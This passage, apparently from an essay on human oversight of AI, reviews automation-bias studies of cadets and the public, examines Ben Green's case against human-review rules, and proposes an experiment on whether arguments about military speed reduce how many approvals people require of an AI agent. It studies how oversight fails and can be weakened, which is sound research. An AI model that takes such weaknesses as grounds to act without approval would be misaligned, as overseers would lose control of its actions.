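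Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because people who made a mistake were right to switch if the advice was good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured how often people followed wrong advice. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These figures understate the problem because about half of all the advice was correct. The researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

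Kahn and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that military training helps. But the cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but the groups also took the test three years apart.

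Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include people whose first answer was already correct and who had nothing to change. The number of trials analyzed is close to the total in which AI gave any advice on the easier pictures.

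Neither experiment isolates the effect of time pressure. The researchers varied the time limit together with how much of the aircraft was visible, so either could explain a worse result. A direct test would show the same pictures for 7 seconds to some people and 30 seconds to others. Neither study included a civilian task, although Horowitz and Kahn recommended adding one.

### Green's case against human-review rules

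If reviewers often miss errors, a rule that requires review may do harm. Ben Green made this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases.
2. A rule requiring human oversight therefore does not prevent the harm it is meant to prevent.
3. The rule nevertheless makes officials and the public feel safe about using the algorithm.
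4. Agencies can therefore adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the results.

Suppose caseworkers make 60 mistakes in 1,000 benefit claims, and an algorithm would make 100. A reviewer catches 20 of the algorithm's mistakes, leaving 80. If the agency bought the algorithm only because it could promise human review, the rule has led to 20 more wrong decisions. If the agency would have bought it anyway, the reviewer has prevented 20 wrong decisions. Whether the rule does harm therefore depends on Green's third step, which is a claim about how agencies choose software. Experiments on individual reviewers cannot test that claim.

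The Office of Personnel Management's 2026 advice on hiring software comes close to the loophole Green described, because it lets an agency cite independent human review as grounds for skipping other safeguards. Such loopholes may be easier to defend because large majorities say they want a human to make the final decision, and an agency can promise that even if the reviewer catches no errors.

One reply is that review can improve. The West Point results suggest that some people resist bad advice much better than others, so an agency could test its reviewers with planted errors before counting them as a safeguard. This answers Green's first step only if agencies run these tests.

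Another reply applies to agents that act for a particular person, because that person's approval gives the agent information it lacks. A caseworker checking a risk score may know less than the software does, but a manager usually knows whether the company meant to pay a given supplier $40,000. This is a good reason to ask for approval of a few important actions, but not of hundreds of routine commands.

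A defender of approval could also argue that someone has to answer for the decision. Green's fourth step is a reason to be wary of that argument, because a caseworker who could not have noticed the error may take the blame instead of the agency that bought the bad software.

Green's argument is not about military competition, so if a regulator dropped an approval rule because of that argument, the decision would not be evidence for the erosion claim.

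### An experiment that could test the erosion claim

A researcher could test the claim fairly cheaply by randomly assigning 3,000 adults to read one of three texts of equal length about the same AI agent:

- **Military speed:** the side that decides faster wins, rivals are letting AI act within seconds, and waiting for approval means falling behind.
- **Commercial efficiency:** waiting for approval wastes employees' time and raises costs.
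- **Neutral:** the agent can carry out tasks with or without asking first.

The military text would have to argue for fast decisions, not just fast adoption.

Participants would then set up the agent for a small company. For each of a dozen actions, they would choose whether the agent may act alone, must ask first or may never take the action. The actions could include drafting an email, sending it, paying $40, paying $40,000, deleting records, rejecting a job applicant and disconnecting an infected laptop. Participants would also answer a question about intercepting a missile, to check whether the military text had any persuasive effect.

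The erosion claim predicts that people who read the military text will require fewer approvals for ordinary office work than those who read the neutral one. If the commercial text has the same effect, any argument for speed may produce it, and the military framing adds nothing to the effect. The confinement claim predicts a change in the missile answer and perhaps the laptop answer, but not in the payments. If even the missile answer stays the same, the text was probably too weak to test either claim.

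With 1,000 people in each group, the experiment would usually detect a difference of about six percentage points on a single action. Choices on a form may not match behavior, so a second version could give participants a working agent and a small bonus that they lose if the agent makes a serious mistake. The researcher could count how many approval requests participants turn off.

Reading a text for two minutes is a poor substitute for hearing speeches about a race for years, and the neutral group will have heard some of those speeches too. A finding of no difference would therefore be evidence against a quick effect of the argument, but not against a slow one. To look for a slow effect, the researcher could give the same people the same list of actions every year, with no text to read first.
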